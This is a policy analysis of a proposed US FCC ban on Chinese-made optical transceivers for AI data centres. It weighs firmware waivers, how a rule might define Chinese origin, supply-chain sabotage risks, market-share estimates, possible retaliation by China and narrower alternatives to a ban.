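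The original waivers ran until January 2027 for drones and March 2027 for routers. In May the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended both until at least 1 January 2029. According to CEPro's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029*, the waivers cover updates that keep devices working, including those that "patch vulnerabilities". The Legal 500 reports that the FCC has granted similar waivers each time it has listed a category of foreign products, and has proposed making some of its waivers permanent.

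The waivers are sensible, since a router without security patches is an easy target for anyone on the internet. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that a foreign maker's ability to change firmware is an unacceptable risk. In practice, the FCC has treated unpatched flaws as the more urgent danger.

If the FCC granted the same waiver for transceivers, Innolight could keep supplying firmware for its modules already in American data centres and for the older models it was still selling. A ban would limit the number of exposed modules without making the existing ones safer. Refusing the waiver would be less risky for transceivers than for routers, because outsiders can usually reach a transceiver only through the switch or adapter that holds it. But operators would lose fixes for unreliable links and have to replace modules that a small firmware change could have repaired.

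### Company, factory or design

The effect of a ban depends on how it defines a Chinese transceiver. Innolight and its rivals have built factories in Thailand and other parts of Southeast Asia, and Innolight uses the brand TeraHop outside China. Cignal AI asks whether a TeraHop module assembled in Malaysia would count as Chinese if its signal processor came from Marvell and its optics from Lumentum, both American companies.

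The table shows how four possible rules would treat a new model.

| What the rule follows | Innolight's own design, built in Thailand | An American company's design, built by Innolight in Thailand | An American company's design, built in its own factory in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company named on the list | Banned | Banned if Innolight counts as the producer | Allowed |
| Factory in China | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
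| Any foreign factory, with exemptions | Banned unless exempt | Banned unless exempt | Banned unless exempt |
| Control of the design and firmware | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |

Reuters' sources describe the third rule, which would match the FCC's treatment of drones and routers. Cignal AI thinks the report hints at a rule based on which company makes the transceiver. The two rules could have much the same effect if the government exempted most non-Chinese suppliers from the third rule. Cignal AI also argues that makers could easily get around a country-of-origin rule. They could if the rule covered only factories in China, but moving production from China to Thailand would not help under the "Buy American" test.

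The last rule makes the most sense against malicious updates, because the risk comes from whoever writes and signs the firmware. The factory matters more for hidden parts, because its workers could add them to anyone's design. None of the FCC's category entries is based on control of the firmware. The closest proposal would have barred components from any company that a foreign adversary controls or has legal power over. In July the FCC declined to adopt it, citing "minimal record evidence" and "enormous practical challenges", though it may revisit the idea.

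### Firmware as the reason for a ban

Supporters of the ban point out that a maker can change a transceiver's behaviour after a buyer has tested it. In its order, the FCC makes this argument about logic-bearing components in general, which can receive firmware updates, respond to remote signals and activate dormant code. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, named transceivers specifically in their comments to the FCC.

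Of the three dangers in the Reuters report, Quinn considers only interrupted service plausible for a transceiver. The technical evidence broadly supports this, since a module can easily cut its own link but could store or send out a model only with difficulty. Quinn's argument that encryption rules out spying is less convincing. Microsoft says it encrypts all traffic within and between regions of its Azure cloud by default, but that does not show that every company encrypts the links between GPUs inside a training cluster.

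According to Quinn, nobody has publicly confirmed a hidden implant in a transceiver or any other commercial computing hardware. In 2018 Bloomberg alleged that Chinese spies had put chips on Supermicro's server boards. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and the Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials. The FCC's order refers to malware that wiped satellite modems in 2022, but that malware was sent to the modems by outside attackers, not built in by the makers.

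Researchers have shown that such an implant is possible. One group simulated a subtle change to a chip's circuits in 2013, and another later built a malicious circuit into a working chip. A good implant would be hard to find, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. Still, the government is asking companies to bear the cost of a ban based on what a maker could do, without public evidence that any maker has done it.

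### Chinese law and Chinese companies

The second premise is that the Chinese government could force a manufacturer to help. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, and a company has little chance of resisting such an order in court. The government would also have a motive in a military crisis, when stopping American AI clusters might matter more to it than the company's exports.

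Even under an order, employees would have to write the malicious firmware and keep it secret. If anyone discovered it, Innolight would probably lose most of its business. The company earns 90% of its revenue outside China, according to a Foundation for American Innovation report cited by Reuters, and Cignal AI estimates that large American cloud companies account for over 60% of its sales. That risk gives Innolight a strong reason not to do this voluntarily, but it would matter less to a government that had already decided to give up the trade.

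Other governments also have legal power over hardware makers. China's internet regulator raised a similar concern about NVIDIA, an American company, over its H20 chip. The two cases differ for an American operator because the US government is unlikely to want the operator's clusters to fail.

### How much of the market is Chinese

The third premise is that a few Chinese companies make too large a share of the world's transceivers. Estimates of that share differ partly because they measure different things. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates 2025 transceiver revenue, while Cignal AI counts revenue from optical components for data networks in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* gives a manufacturing capacity figure from TrendForce, a market research company.

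| Estimate | What it measures | Innolight | All Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | Transceiver revenue, 2025 | 27% | About 60% |
| Counterpoint Research | Transceivers supplied | – | Nearly two-thirds |
| Cignal AI | Component revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 34% | About 60% |
| TrendForce | Manufacturing capacity, 2026 | – | About 56% |

The two figures for Innolight are compatible, because Cignal AI says Innolight's share rose from 25% to 34% within a year. Counterpoint Research's figures imply that Chinese modules are cheaper. If Chinese makers supply two-thirds of the modules for 60% of the revenue, their modules cost on average about a quarter less than other makers'.

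A maker that supplies a large share of the modules could do more damage through sabotage, but it is also hard to replace. If an operator bought 34% of its modules from one maker and installed them at random, 1 − 0.66² = 56% of the links would have at least one of that maker's modules, because each link has a module at each end.

Counterpoint Research estimates that Western companies could not replace the Chinese makers' volume within 12 to 24 months, and that restricting imports could delay new clusters by several quarters. Cignal AI expects replacing that volume to take years, and some industry opponents say complying could take up to a decade. The main shortage would be in module assembly and testing, since companies outside China already make most high-end lasers. Innolight's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $2.6 billion, 32 times that of its American competitor Applied Optoelectronics.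 The contract manufacturer Fabrinet could expand, but it already has too few parts to meet demand.

These estimates mostly describe a sudden loss of Chinese supply, whereas the reported draft would leave current models on sale. In the rule's early years, any shortage would depend on how strictly the FCC treated revisions of those models. The next generation, which runs at 3.2 terabits a second, should enter production in 2028, and Innolight would have no existing authorisation for it. Non-Chinese makers would therefore have some time to build factories, but Cignal AI doubts they would invest enough without confidence that Washington would keep the rule. A decade seems a more plausible estimate for replacing every Chinese module and raw material than for adapting to the draft Reuters describes.

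A ban would also affect American chipmakers. According to Counterpoint Research, Innolight and its Chinese rival Eoptolink buy their signal processors from Broadcom and Marvell and many of their lasers from Lumentum and Coherent. The four suppliers would have to find other customers while the remaining module makers expanded.

### The comparison with Huawei

Supporters also want to avoid repeating what happened with Huawei. American telephone companies had installed its equipment before the government decided to remove it, and Reuters describes the removal as slow, expensive and incomplete. A ban on new Chinese transceivers now would stop the number installed from growing.

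Cignal AI rejects the comparison, partly because American networks had only about $150 million of Huawei equipment, whereas all the large cloud companies use Chinese transceivers. But this difference also supports acting early, because even a small installed base can be costly to remove. Congress eventually made nearly $5 billion available to remove and replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker. The research company Yole Group expects annual transceiver sales to rise from $23 billion in 2025 to $112 billion within five years, so most of the modules that will be in American data centres by then have not yet been sold.

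However, a transceiver is much easier to remove than a telephone base station, because a technician can unplug it and leave the switch in place. At five minutes per module, a team of 20 could replace all 120,000 modules in the 20,016-GPU cluster in 500 hours, or about three weeks of round-the-clock work. Obtaining 120,000 replacements would be harder. The ease of removal therefore weakens the comparison with Huawei only if other makers have enough capacity when the government decides it needs them.

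### China's position and possible retaliation

The Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the Reuters report by urging the United States to "stop smearing Chinese companies". It added that China would take "all necessary measures" against any action that caused material harm to its interests. *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that the United States has offered no evidence for its security claims. It describes the proposal as part of an attempt to hold back China's whole AI industry, and predicts that American data centres would suffer most.

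China could retaliate by restricting materials. The lasers in most fast transceivers use indium phosphide, a semiconductor that can produce the right wavelength of light for optical fibre. Cignal AI warns that China's export controls on rare earths could stop production of indium phosphide devices and cut off the supply of optical isolators, which shield lasers from reflected light. Such restrictions would hurt both the companies that would need to replace Innolight under a ban, which make lasers, and Chinese module makers, which buy many of those lasers.

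The US government has already backed down on related measures. In 2025 it exempted transceivers from new tariffs, according to Cignal AI. The Commerce Department also shelved a set of restrictions, including one on Chinese data-centre equipment, after a trade truce that October. Cignal AI therefore doubted in August 2026 that the FCC's ban would take effect. But on 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to stop several other Chinese companies from obtaining American telephone numbers directly, and three days later China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures, according to BGR's *The Latest FCC Ban Is Going After Scam Callers*.

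### Narrower remedies

A ban limited to government systems would require far fewer replacement modules. It would protect the most sensitive work, and a large government customer might persuade non-Chinese makers to expand. But it would leave commercial training clusters exposed, unless they also ran government work on the same network.

Mandatory testing could cover every buyer. The FCC already requires that many wireless devices "contain security features to protect against modification of software by unauthorized parties". A similar rule for transceivers could require each module to check the maker's signature on new firmware. The industry standard leaves the decision to include this check to the maker. The check would stop intruders from installing their own firmware, but it would not stop a maker from installing a malicious version it had signed. To catch that, independent reviewers would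 have to examine each release, as the British centre tried to do for Huawei.

The FCC is also considering whether to require bills of materials, and has asked whether it should limit them to critical components such as semiconductors and optical transceivers. It estimates that a hardware bill of materials would cost up to $10,000 per product.

Operators need no new law to control updates, since they can already refuse to install any firmware that they have not tested.

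| Remedy | Covers commercial clusters | Malicious update from the maker | Hidden function present on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-only ban | No | Protects government systems only | Protects government systems only |
| Required testing | Yes | Helps if reviewers examine every release | May miss it, especially in hardware |
| Operator control of updates | Where operators adopt it | Helps if the operator's tests catch it | Does not help |
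| Ban on new Chinese models | Yes | Older modules remain exposed | Older modules remain exposed |

Of these measures, only the ban would keep hidden functions out of new commercial clusters without anyone having to find them, and only in transceivers from Chinese companies. It would also make operators depend more on the remaining suppliers. Counterpoint Research estimates that Coherent earns 17% of transceiver revenue, which is about 42% of the revenue of non-Chinese makers. If these makers all grew at the same rate to replace the Chinese companies, Coherent would have a larger share of the American market than Innolight has of the world market today. A flaw in Coherent's products or a break-in at the company could then affect more links than before.
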